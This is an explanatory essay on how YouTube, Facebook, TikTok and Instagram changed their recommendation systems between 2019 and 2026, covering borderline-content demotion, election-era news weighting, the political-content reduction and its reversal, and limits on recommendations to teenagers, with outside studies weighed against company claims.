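While Facebook's staff argued over the weights in their formula, YouTube announced on 25 January 2019 that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content, its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. This category included videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. The videos would stay on the site, and YouTube did not announce a new objective for ranking other videos. An engineer had suggested much the same policy more than two years earlier.

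### The proposal YouTube refused

YouTube removed videos that broke its rules and could recommend any others. Before leaving Google in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer, proposed a third tier for videos "close to the line", which would stay up but not be recommended. He argued that people acting in bad faith quickly learn where a line is and stay just inside it. According to the Bloomberg investigation in the Daily Herald, the proposal went to the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down.

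YouTube already had the tool Zunger wanted to use. In its early years, moderators had responded to a rise in videos praising anorexia by restricting some to adults, cutting some from recommendations and deleting others. Goodrow wrote in YouTube's 2021 post that the company had built classifiers in 2011 to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. It demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015, and a year later it began to exclude videos likely to show children in risky situations. Zunger was asking YouTube to extend this practice to a more political class of video, so YouTube probably refused for policy reasons, not technical ones.

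Two years of scandals followed. Advertisers began their boycott in March 2017. That November, YouTube removed thousands of channels or cut them off from advertising. The Bloomberg reporters thought it did so mainly because of press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children. One channel, Toy Freaks, had more than eight million subscribers and showed a father's two daughters vomiting or in extreme pain.

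In February 2018 a video claiming that victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were "crisis actors" went viral on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, but management rejected the idea. According to the Bloomberg article in the Daily Herald, the person who described the decision did not know why management made it, but noted that YouTube was then trying to make viewing time for news grow faster. Chief executive Susan Wojcicki instead announced small text boxes linking to Wikipedia and similar sites beneath videos that questioned well-established facts. The boxes did not affect how widely the system recommended those videos. Over the following year, conspiracy theories about vaccines and Hillary Clinton angered lawmakers eager to regulate technology companies.

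In the November 2017 Reuters report carried by Arab News, former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot worried that YouTube would not act until public outcry grew severe or its existing methods began to reduce watch time. The first condition fits well, since YouTube refused the idea before the scandals and adopted it after them. There is no public sign that watch time had fallen.

In its announcement, YouTube (2019) presented the demotion as another improvement to recommendations, after its work on clickbait and on feeds that kept showing cookie videos to someone who had watched one recipe. It mentioned neither advertisers nor lawmakers. But a month later, after a burst of press coverage, the company said it was also placing some anti-vaccination videos in the new category. Chaslot's prediction doesn't fit every correction, because Goodrow says YouTube demoted tabloid videos in 2015 after noticing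 them on homepages.

### How the system identifies a borderline video

To identify borderline videos, YouTube pays outside evaluators to judge whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive, is insensitive or intolerant, or could cause harm. Each video they review receives up to nine opinions, and certified experts handle some subjects. Doctors, for example, assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube combines the answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. It then trains machine-learning models to predict the evaluators' judgments and applies those models to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube demotes any video the models classify as borderline.

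The evaluators work from public guidelines, which Gizmodo identified as Google's guidelines for rating search results. The document runs to more than 160 pages, and Gizmodo reported that a company spokesperson refused to explain on the record how much of it applied to YouTube, so outsiders can't tell which of its rules matter there.

The evaluators can mark down a false video that its audience enjoyed, which satisfaction surveys could not do. Goodrow wrote that clicks, watch time and survey answers "can be overruled" by the company's responsibility to society. In practice, YouTube overrides its objective only for one class of videos. The ordinary ranking therefore determines what replaces a demoted video, which could be a milder video from the same channel.

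YouTube made a second change that comes closer to altering the objective. Since 2017 it has favoured sources it considers authoritative in search results and "watch next" panels for news and information. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* says that quality of information matters "much more than engagement" for subjects such as news, science and history. The change affects how ordinary videos on those subjects rank against each other.

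YouTube rolled out the demotion slowly, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States. By December 2019 it covered Britain, Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets, and YouTube had started introducing it in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. According to a YouTube fact sheet, it reached every market where the company operates by March 2021, more than two years after the announcement.

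### What the 70 percent figure leaves out

In December 2019 YouTube reported that it had launched over 30 changes since January to reduce recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation. It said the changes had led to an average 70 percent drop in US watch time of this content from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The figure compares average watch time from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level when YouTube first took action in January.

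It does not count viewing that began with a subscription, a search or a link on another site. YouTube had exempted the first two from the start, saying that borderline videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. The numbers in this example are invented:

| How viewers reached borderline videos | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-subscribed recommendations | 40 | 12 |
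| Subscriptions | 30 | 30 |
| Search | 15 | 15 |
| Links from other sites | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

A 70 percent fall in the first row reduces total viewing by 28 percent. YouTube has not published figures for the other rows, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

YouTube gave no absolute numbers either. It said that borderline content made up a fraction of 1 percent of what Americans watched on the site, a smaller share than meditation videos. People worldwide had been watching a billion hours of YouTube a day since 2016. If a tenth of a percent of that was borderline content, it would amount to a million hours a day.

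YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline, and it did not explain how it identified the ones it measured. If it used the same classifier that demotes them, any video the classifier missed would be missing from both sides of the comparison. YouTube said it was exploring ways to bring in external researchers, but it published the 70 percent figure without an outside check.

YouTube later set a goal of keeping views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5 percent of all views. This may not be a demanding target, since by YouTube's own account such content already made up less than 1 percent of US viewing from all sources. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that consumption of borderline content from recommendations was "significantly below 1%". Tubefilter (2022) probably misread a similar statement by Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, to mean that less than 1 percent of borderline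 views came from recommendations, which would be a far more impressive result. Goodrow had claimed only that borderline videos got most of their views from other sources, which would be an odd way to describe more than 99 percent.

### If demotion was cheap, why did it take so long?

Goodrow argued that YouTube had little to lose by demoting borderline videos. His main evidence was that demoting tabloid-style videos in 2015 raised watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. He also pointed to advertisers' reluctance to appear beside borderline videos. YouTube's surveys suggested that most viewers did not want these recommendations and that many found them upsetting.

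If all this is right, YouTube had good commercial reasons to accept Zunger's proposal in 2016. It may have refused because the benefit was hard to see at the time. The tabloid test had shown a loss before a gain, and in 2016 YouTube's engineers were seeking very small improvements to reach a billion hours a day, so even a temporary loss would have looked serious.

The tabloid result is weak evidence of how demoting borderline videos affected watch time, because the two kinds of video may draw different audiences. Sensational tabloid videos had been appearing on homepages, where they could annoy a broad audience, while a conspiracy channel may have a small audience that watches for hours. The internal experiment in early 2018 that ranked "alt-right" videos alongside music and sports by engagement gave staff some reason to expect a real loss of watch time. YouTube presumably measured the 2019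 demotion's effect on total watch time, but its accounts of the change give no figure.

In the Bloomberg investigation carried by the Daily Herald, current and former employees described leaders who were unable or unwilling to act for fear of "throttling engagement". In October 2017, a year after YouTube's managers refused Zunger, Wojcicki proposed rewarding engagement more directly by paying creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if the videos carried no advertisements. Two people familiar with the exchange said Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, turned the plan down partly because he thought it might make filter bubbles worse. Another person said the plan was too complicated.

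Legal caution may have contributed too. One former executive said that lawyers had told employees outside the moderation team not to look for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken the company's legal position. A system that rates videos that almost break the rules produces that kind of knowledge. YouTube also had few people to do the work. A former employee said that at the end of 2017, fewer than 20 people worked on "trust and safety", the unit in charge of content policies.

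A YouTube spokeswoman disputed that the company put engagement first. She said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems and that since 2017 it had recommended videos using a metric called "responsibility", which included survey answers. YouTube declined to describe the metric more fully. Demotion probably cost YouTube a modest amount of money, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

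### Did YouTube recommend fewer conspiracy videos?

The best independent test began before the announcement. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They started from the latest video on each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

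The researchers trained a classifier to recognize conspiracy videos from their titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. They tested it on videos that a person had labelled separately. Of the videos it flagged, 78 percent were conspiratorial, and it caught 86 percent of all the conspiratorial videos in the test. The researchers then adjusted their estimates for the false alarms.

At the end of 2018, conspiracy videos made up almost 10 percent of these recommendations. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3 percent around the start of June, so YouTube had clearly made a substantial change. But the researchers also calculated a share that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see. That share rose again after its low point, and by early 2020 it was only 40 percent below its level at the time of the announcement.

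This doesn't directly contradict YouTube's 70 percent figure, because the company measured watch time across the US site, while Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations beside a selection of channels. But their data suggest that YouTube chose a flattering starting point, since January 2019 came just after a boom in conspiracy recommendations.

The researchers offered three possible reasons for the rebound. Creators may have learned to avoid demotion, YouTube may have been replacing manual decisions with automated ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. The study's evidence is not enough to show which of these happened, and only the last would mean that YouTube had partly reversed its policy.

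The demotion seemed to apply mostly to whole channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20 percent of the recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5 percent. The share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Most of these five mixed conspiratorial videos with ordinary ones.

Recommendations also varied by subject. Faddoul and colleagues found few for videos about the flat Earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the examples in YouTube's announcement. They found none for videos promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. YouTube still regularly recommended videos about prophecies, aliens and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret elite inside the US government. The researchers concluded that what to demote was "a question of policy more than technology".

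Chaslot was a longstanding critic of YouTube, but the researchers credited the company with a real reduction and published their training data. A bigger limitation is that they collected recommendations without logging in or building up a viewing history, so they didn't measure what YouTube recommended to people who already watched conspiracy videos.

### Fewer links on Twitter and Reddit

People can also find YouTube videos through links on other sites, which YouTube's recommender does not control. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) tested whether the demotion reduced sharing on other sites. They searched 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from October 2018 to May 2019 for YouTube links.

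They compared 6,752 conspiracy videos identified by Faddoul and colleagues with three larger groups: all available videos from 80 channels specializing in conspiracies, videos from politically extreme "alternative influence" channels, and mainstream news videos. The table shows how each group's average share of YouTube links changed after the announcement.

| Group | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
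| Individual conspiracy videos | −21% | −41% |
| Alternative influence channels | −5% | −19% |
| Conspiracy channels, all videos | +29% | +5% |
| Mainstream news | +46% | +19% |

Averages like these can mislead if sharing was already rising or falling. Buntain and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series, a model that looks for a break at a known date:

ln(v + 1) = β₁ ln(V + 1) + β₂ ln(u + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

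Here v is the number of a group's videos that people shared that day, V is the number of all YouTube videos shared that day, and u is the previous day's v. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, so β₃ measures a sudden jump. The variable d counts the days since the announcement, so β₄ measures an effect that builds over time.

Shares of individual conspiracy videos fell by roughly 0.7 percent a day (β₄ was −0.0079 on Twitter and −0.0059 on Reddit). The decline for alternative influence channels was about 0.3 percent a day. Buntain and colleagues cite a Queensland University of Technology report that found these channels' share of YouTube recommendations dropped from 7.8 percent in early February 2019 to 0.4 percent later that month.

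The model showed no downward trend for the conspiracy channels on either site, and on Reddit it showed a jump of about 16 percent. The channels may have deleted their worst videos and made tamer ones. A more worrying possibility is that YouTube replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with milder ones from the same channels. The Reddit result is not very firm, because the raw figures rose more on Twitter, where the model showed no significant change.

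The decline for individual videos may also reflect their age. YouTube had recommended the listed videos often, many of them during the boom in late 2018, and most videos attract fewer links as they get older. Buntain and colleagues acknowledged other problems, including that they did not know which videos YouTube had demoted and that they measured links, not views. When they manually checked the mainstream videos on the conspiracy list, they also found some that did not belong there, mostly news items about UFOs. Some of the apparent rebound that Faddoul and colleagues found may therefore have come from ordinary videos about strange subjects.

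Buntain and colleagues still thought demotion could be a better response than deletion. In May 2020 YouTube removed *Plandemic*, a film making false claims about vaccines and the pandemic. Users uploaded copies for the rest of the month and shared the film on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. But creators can't challenge a mistaken demotion as they can a deletion, because YouTube doesn't tell them when it has classified a video as borderline.

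### Viewers who already watch conspiracy videos

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, studied how a viewer's watch history affects recommendations. In March 2021 they ran 50 simulated viewers, ten for each of five conspiracy topics. Each one watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. They closely followed the method of a mid-2019 study so they could compare the results.

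The researchers scored each recommendation 1 if it promoted the conspiracy theory, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked the theory. These are the average scores after the viewers had watched the promoting videos:

| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | none |
| Chemtrails (aircraft spraying chemicals) | 0.05 | 0.03 | none |
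| Flat Earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | none |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | worse |

The overall average hardly changed, although Tomlein and colleagues had expected YouTube's promises to bring an improvement. On vaccines, the share of recommendations promoting misinformation rose from 1 to 8 percent. This was a poor result for a subject YouTube had added to its borderline category two years earlier, although the pandemic had also produced many new vaccine videos.

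The comparison suggests that progress stalled after the first reductions. It can't show that the 2019 demotion failed, because the earlier study took place about five months after YouTube began it.

Viewing history mattered for some topics. The share of recommendations promoting 9/11 conspiracies rose from 14 to 43 percent as the simulated viewers watched more conspiracy videos, then fell to 13 percent after they watched the debunking videos. The share for moon landing conspiracies did not change significantly in either phase. Faddoul and colleagues used no viewing history, so a test like theirs would have missed the effect for 9/11.

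*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger audit, with 100,000 simulated users. Accounts that blindly followed the recommendations received ideologically biased ones, which implies that the recommender causes at least part of the bias.

Studies that followed real users for many months are more reassuring. They found that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos over time or during longer sessions. Those who watched such videos also tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. These findings are compatible with the studies of simulated users, which show what the recommender offers someone who accepts every recommendation, as most people don't.

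*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (2022) identifies two of the routes that YouTube's 70 percent figure leaves out. If committed viewers mainly arrive through subscriptions and links, the demotion may protect people who would have come across these videos by chance but have little effect on the existing audience. The researchers found no general "rabbit hole" of radicalization and, according to Popular Science, suggested that YouTube's 2019 changes might be the reason. Their evidence is also consistent with a recommender that never radicalized many people.

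### The demotion in 2026

YouTube has not announced an end to the demotion. Its policy pages still described it in June 2025, and one said YouTube's systems "do not proactively recommend" borderline content.

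## 2020 to 2026: Facebook's election and political-content changes, and their reversal

YouTube has kept demoting borderline content since 2019, but Facebook undid many of the changes it made around the 2020 US presidential election, some within weeks and one after almost four years. Leaks from the company also give unusually direct evidence of the downside of one change.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

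In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. The more people a post had reached, the more likely users were to call it bad, which alarmed some employees. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments that followed.

The team trained a model to predict which posts would get that label, and demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. Executives very closely watched how often people opened Facebook, which the company measures as "sessions." "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary, so the team tried something else.

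In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

A weak demotion can cover many posts and still change little. For example, if one post scores 400 and another scores 300, halving the first score moves that post below the second, but cutting it by 20 percent, to 320, leaves it on top. A weak demotion changes the order only where two scores were already close, which may be why the second version did not affect sessions.

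This is the clearest recorded case of Facebook weighing a specific harm against use of the app, because staff tested two strengths of the same remedy and the company chose the one that didn't measurably reduce use. But the account depends on a leaked summary that Facebook never published. Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell, how many objectionable posts disappeared, or how long the tests lasted. The decision would look much worse if sessions fell by 0.1 percent than if they fell by 5 percent. The drop might also have been temporary. When Facebook tested its quality signals for two years, an early drop in activity became a gain.

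Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no authority over decisions. Neither point contradicts the summary, since the effect on sessions could have been decisive without being the only consideration.

### A heavier weight on news quality

Facebook also gave news publishers a secret score, called news ecosystem quality (NEQ), based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally played a minor part in ranking. In the days after the election of 3 November 2020, employees showed Mark Zuckerberg that stories with false or misleading claims about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on the site. He agreed to give NEQ more weight.

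According to employees who spoke to Roose and colleagues, the change made CNN, The New York Times and NPR much more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, less visible. Some staff asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay.

Facebook introduced the heavier weight on 7 November, began to reduce it on 1 December and dropped it on 10 December. It brought the weight back on 13 January 2021, a week after the riot at the US Capitol, and dropped it again on 16 February.

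Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, said that "there has never been a plan to make these permanent". The weighting was one of 63 "break glass" measures that Facebook had prepared for the election and its aftermath. Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* reports that Osborne also called it a temporary change to limit the spread of inaccurate claims about the election. These statements explain why staff should have expected the change to end, but they don't explain why better news in the feed was desirable only in an emergency.

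Twitter made retweeting harder for the election by encouraging people to add a comment first, and sharing fell by 20 percent. Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation* reports that Twitter, like Facebook, reversed its change, and went back to one-click retweets in December.

Facebook did keep a few measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the Capitol riot. The memo describes only 12 of the 63 measures. As far as the committee's documents show, Facebook never stopped demoting videos from publishers with low NEQ scores and kept excluding groups less than 21 days old from its recommendations.

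It withdrew a more ambitious measure, called proportional demotion, in early December and restored it after the riot. This measure cut a post's distribution in proportion to the system's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement:

new distribution = old distribution × (1 − confidence)

A post that the system rated 30 percent likely to break the rules would lose 30 percent of its distribution. Internal messages suggest that the method worked very well, but to catch most of the harmful posts, Facebook had to act on low-confidence predictions. Executives hesitated because doing so would also demote many harmless posts.

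Facebook also kept using milder signals of news quality. In a January 2021 update to *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020), the company said that articles without original reporting or analysis would get less distribution. In December 2021 it stopped considering whether publishers were open about who wrote their articles, because this signal had no significant effect on the news people saw.

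### The experiment that ran during the emergency

The emergency measures complicated a well-known study of Facebook's influence on the election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site and saw more political and untrustworthy content. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed, which made Facebook's algorithm appear to protect against misinformation.

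But for much of that time, Facebook was not using its usual algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a dataset from Facebook's parent company, Meta, to count views of more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of those views was around 24 percent lower from election day until 8 March 2021. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of the advantage that Guess and colleagues found may have come from the temporary measures.

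A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24 percent throughout the experiment. The ranked feed then had 0.591 times the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed, and without the measures it would have had:

0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78

On that assumption, the ordinary algorithm would have reduced the untrustworthy share by about 22 percent, not 40.9 percent. The true figure was probably between the two, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. So the ordinary algorithm may well have done better than a chronological feed, but by less than the study suggests.

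The calculation is only a guide, because the teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues judged news outlets by independent ratings of their factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues classed content as untrustworthy if it came from users with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate. The NEQ weighting can't explain the whole 24 percent either, because Facebook had switched it off for more than a month of the period.

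Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the responses to the criticism. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions and pointed out that they had always compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. Meta, which had funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

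Both sides seem to agree that the results do not apply to Facebook's algorithm in general. Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a platform could improve its algorithm while researchers study it and change it back afterwards. They don't show that Facebook did this deliberately, and the company had an obvious other reason to act in November 2020.

### Turning down politics

In February 2021, as it was ending the second round of NEQ weighting, Facebook started to reduce political content of every kind. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, wrote that the company was responding to frequent complaints from people who didn't want politics to take over their News Feed. Zuckerberg had told investors in late January that he wanted to "turn down the temperature and discourage divisive conversations" (SiliconANGLE, *Facebook will now start reducing the amount of political content*,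 2021). Hagey and Horwitz accept that user surveys encouraged the change, but also connect it to criticism of how protesters had used Facebook before the Capitol riot.

Facebook introduced the reduction in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Tests that reduce the distribution of political posts for a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the US |
| August 2021 | Wider tests that give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to predicted negative feedback |
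| July 2022 | Lower weights for comments and shares on political posts worldwide |
| April 2023 | More weight on predicted survey answers, and limits on showing several political posts in a row |

The February tests only demoted political posts, while the later changes altered what Facebook optimized for when ranking them. A political post that started a quarrel now lost more of its score than one that people just liked. Staff had been asking for something like this since they noticed what the meaningful social interactions formula was rewarding.

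Facebook said in May 2022 that people in the tests reported seeing less content they did not find valuable. Two months later, it justified the worldwide launch by saying the new weights were an effective way to reduce political content. A system could reduce political content without making the feed more valuable to people, by removing good and bad political posts alike. Facebook said political content made up about 3 percent of what people saw, but it published no comparison of the share before and after the change.

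Facebook exempted official government agencies and health authorities from the first tests, but not news publishers. It told The Washington Times (2021) that it was demoting political content across the board to avoid affecting any single brand or publisher. Nieman Lab's *Some Facebook users will “temporarily” see less political content in their feeds* (2021) pointed out that nobody knew how the classifier would treat breaking news. By August Facebook was warning publishers that they might lose traffic.

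### What happened to news

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) measured the effect from outside the company in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 national US news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025, with 7.9 billion user reactions to them. For comparison, they collected posts from 21 large pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

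Reactions to news posts fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78 percent. News organizations had not cut back on posting. These are the researchers' estimates for a typical news post:

| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 to April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
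| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

The 78 percent fall corresponds to the drop from 2,397 to 520. The higher figure comes from a period that included a presidential election and the first year of the pandemic, so reactions would probably have fallen afterwards under any algorithm. But the fall from the calmer period before April 2020 is still about two-thirds.

To separate Facebook's changes from wider trends, Talaga and colleagues divided the change in news reactions by the change in reactions to the other pages:

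effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (other pages after ÷ other pages before)

For the whole period, the rounded figures give 0.22 ÷ 1.78, or about 0.12. By this estimate, news posts received about an eighth of the reactions they would have had if their reactions had changed at the same rate as those of the other pages.

That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. A feed has limited room, so if Facebook shows fewer news stories, it shows more of something else, and Netflix and Walmart may have gained partly because news lost space. The method also assumes that interest in news and in football would otherwise have risen and fallen together.

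The timing partly supports the researchers' case. They used a statistical method to find dates when reactions shifted, without using the dates of Facebook's algorithm changes. Two large drops, in April 2022 and June 2023, occurred close to the dates of Facebook announcements about political content. But the researchers catalogued 399 company announcements, so a match in time is not strong evidence by itself. In June 2023 Meta was also about to block news in Canada. The evidence from outside Facebook is better. Visits to a subset of the news organizations' own websites stayed fairly stable, and news sharing did not fall in the same way on other platforms.

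Reactions are also only a proxy for views, although the researchers checked the two against each other. Facebook had reduced the weight of comments and shares, so the system may have favoured political posts that people read without responding to. Even so, a fall this large is hard to explain without Facebook's changes.

### January 2025: politics returns

On 7 January 2025, two months after Donald Trump won a second term, Meta announced that it would bring political content back. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to return to the company's roots in free expression, and complained that governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship.

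Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, gave two more practical reasons for the reversal in posts that The Washington Times (2025) quoted. He said that many people had made it clear they wanted political content, and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around what counted as political. He had long opposed recommending such content from accounts people didn't follow.

Meta withdrew other limits at the same time. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* highlights two sentences near the end of Meta's announcement that said the company demoted too much content merely because it predicted the content might break the rules. Tech Policy Press' *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that the ranking changes mattered more than the end of Meta's US fact-checking programme, which was the focus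 of press coverage. By one estimate, fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the US in January 2020, far too few to affect what hundreds of millions of people saw.

Talaga and colleagues found that reactions per news post rose by 88 percent around this time, from 633 to 1,193. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The rise is hard to attribute to the new policy, because the statistical method places it in early December, about a month before the announcement, with a margin of error of several weeks. The election and the start of Trump's presidency would have increased interest in news anyway. The data end on 13 February 2025, so they cover only about five weeks of the new policy.

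As of July 2026, the reversal was still in place. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, Meta promises to treat political content "more like other types of content" and says it may recommend such content from accounts people do not follow. Meta doesn't say whether comments and shares on political posts have regained their old weight.

Users can still choose to see less politics, but Meta has reversed the default. When Facebook added a setting for political content in September 2024, people had to change it to see more; by May 2025, they had to change it to see less. Few people change such settings, so the new default probably matters more than the option to change it.

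### Pressure or mistake?

One explanation is that Facebook keeps a correction only while somebody is pressing for it. The NEQ weighting fits this best. Facebook introduced it when the election was in dispute, dropped it when the danger seemed to have passed, restored it after a riot and dropped it again within five weeks. In November 2020, the civil rights leader Vanita Gupta had told Roose and colleagues that she feared the company would reverse the changes even though the conditions that prompted them remained.

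The political-content reduction also began soon after the riot and ended just before Trump returned to office. Facebook had justified it by saying users wanted less political content, and Mosseri justified ending it by saying they wanted more, but Meta published no survey showing that people had changed their minds.

Facebook was also under pressure from the right throughout. Former and current employees told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed a tool to notify people who had shared false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. They also said the policy team had limited a tool for demoting posts that attract hateful comments. Rosen denied that politics was the reason, saying the first tool was less effective than hoped and the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments.

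But pressure does not fully explain the reduction in political content. Facebook extended it in 2022 and tightened it in 2023, long after the riot, and kept it through the 2024 election. If the company had only been waiting for criticism to fade, it could have stopped much earlier. Reducing politics may have suited Facebook for other reasons, such as avoiding accusations of bias from either party.

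The other explanation is that the reduction was a mistake, and that Meta was right to end it. The best evidence for this is that reputable news organizations lost much of their audience on Facebook. Low-quality outlets fell the most, since they had drawn the most reactions around elections, but by 2023 outlets of every quality were at a similarly low level. Mosseri's point about the red line is also reasonable, because a classifier has to assign a category to stories like a hospital closing, which may be local news, health news or politics.

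If that was the mistake, however, the reversal doesn't seem to have corrected it. Readers who wanted serious reporting had lost it along with the false stories, and the highest-quality outlets did not recover in the short period that Talaga and colleagues could observe. The material that had most worried Facebook's staff in 2020 came back first.

The two explanations are compatible. In November 2020, Facebook used a tool, the NEQ weighting, that distinguished high-quality from low-quality news, but withdrew it after a month. It then spent almost four years using a tool that mostly didn't make that distinction. The NEQ weighting had visibly helped some publishers and hurt others, while an across-the-board reduction in political content was easier to defend as neutral, even though it did more damage to legitimate news.

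## 2021 to 2026: Limits on recommendations to teenagers, and changes required by law

While Facebook was reducing political content for all its users, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram started to limit recommendations in narrower cases, mostly for teenagers. Internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 included research in which Instagram's staff found that the app made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. In September 2022 a London coroner concluded that online material had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of content about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest.

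These harms are harder to define than clickbait because one video about a diet or a breakup is usually harmless, and the harm starts when someone sees dozens. A recommender that learns from what people watch will show dozens of these videos to anyone who lingers on them, including people who linger because they are unhappy.

### TikTok breaks up runs of similar videos

TikTok's main page, the For You feed, is a continuous stream of short videos, many of them from strangers. In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021), TikTok said its system already avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. It was now "testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar content" on topics such as extreme dieting, fitness, sadness and breakups. It was also trying to detect when a person's recommendations had narrowed to a few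 kinds of video, such as videos about loneliness or weight loss, that broke no rules but could do harm if they made up most of what the person watched.

The announcement covered users of all ages, but TikTok promised only tests. It did not say how many similar videos it would allow or how far apart it would place them. Likes, follows and past viewing still determined what each person saw, so TikTok had added an exception to its ranking without changing what the ranking optimized.

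TikTok credited the change to conversations with experts in medicine, clinical psychology and AI ethics. Parisi (2021), in *TikTok Adjusts Feed to Curb Repetition, Offers Users Control*, pointed instead to recent hearings in which regulators had criticized social media companies for promoting content that might harm children. TikTok's own staff may also have warned the company. Sulkin and Block (2025), in *Is Social Media the New Big Tobacco?*, describe a court filing in which people suing TikTok allege that its trust and safety team in 2021 rated as "HIGH" the risk of the algorithm driving users into silos of suicide and self-harm material.

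### YouTube's list of topics

In November 2023 YouTube began to limit repeated recommendations to teenagers in the United States for three categories of video: those that compare physical features and idealize some over others, those that idealize particular body weights or fitness levels, and those that show "social aggression", meaning non-contact fights and intimidation. A committee of outside specialists in child development and children's media helped choose the categories. YouTube reasoned that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards.

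YouTube later extended the limits to teenagers worldwide. Its undated *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* lists three more categories: videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others, that portray delinquency, or that give unrealistic or bad financial advice.

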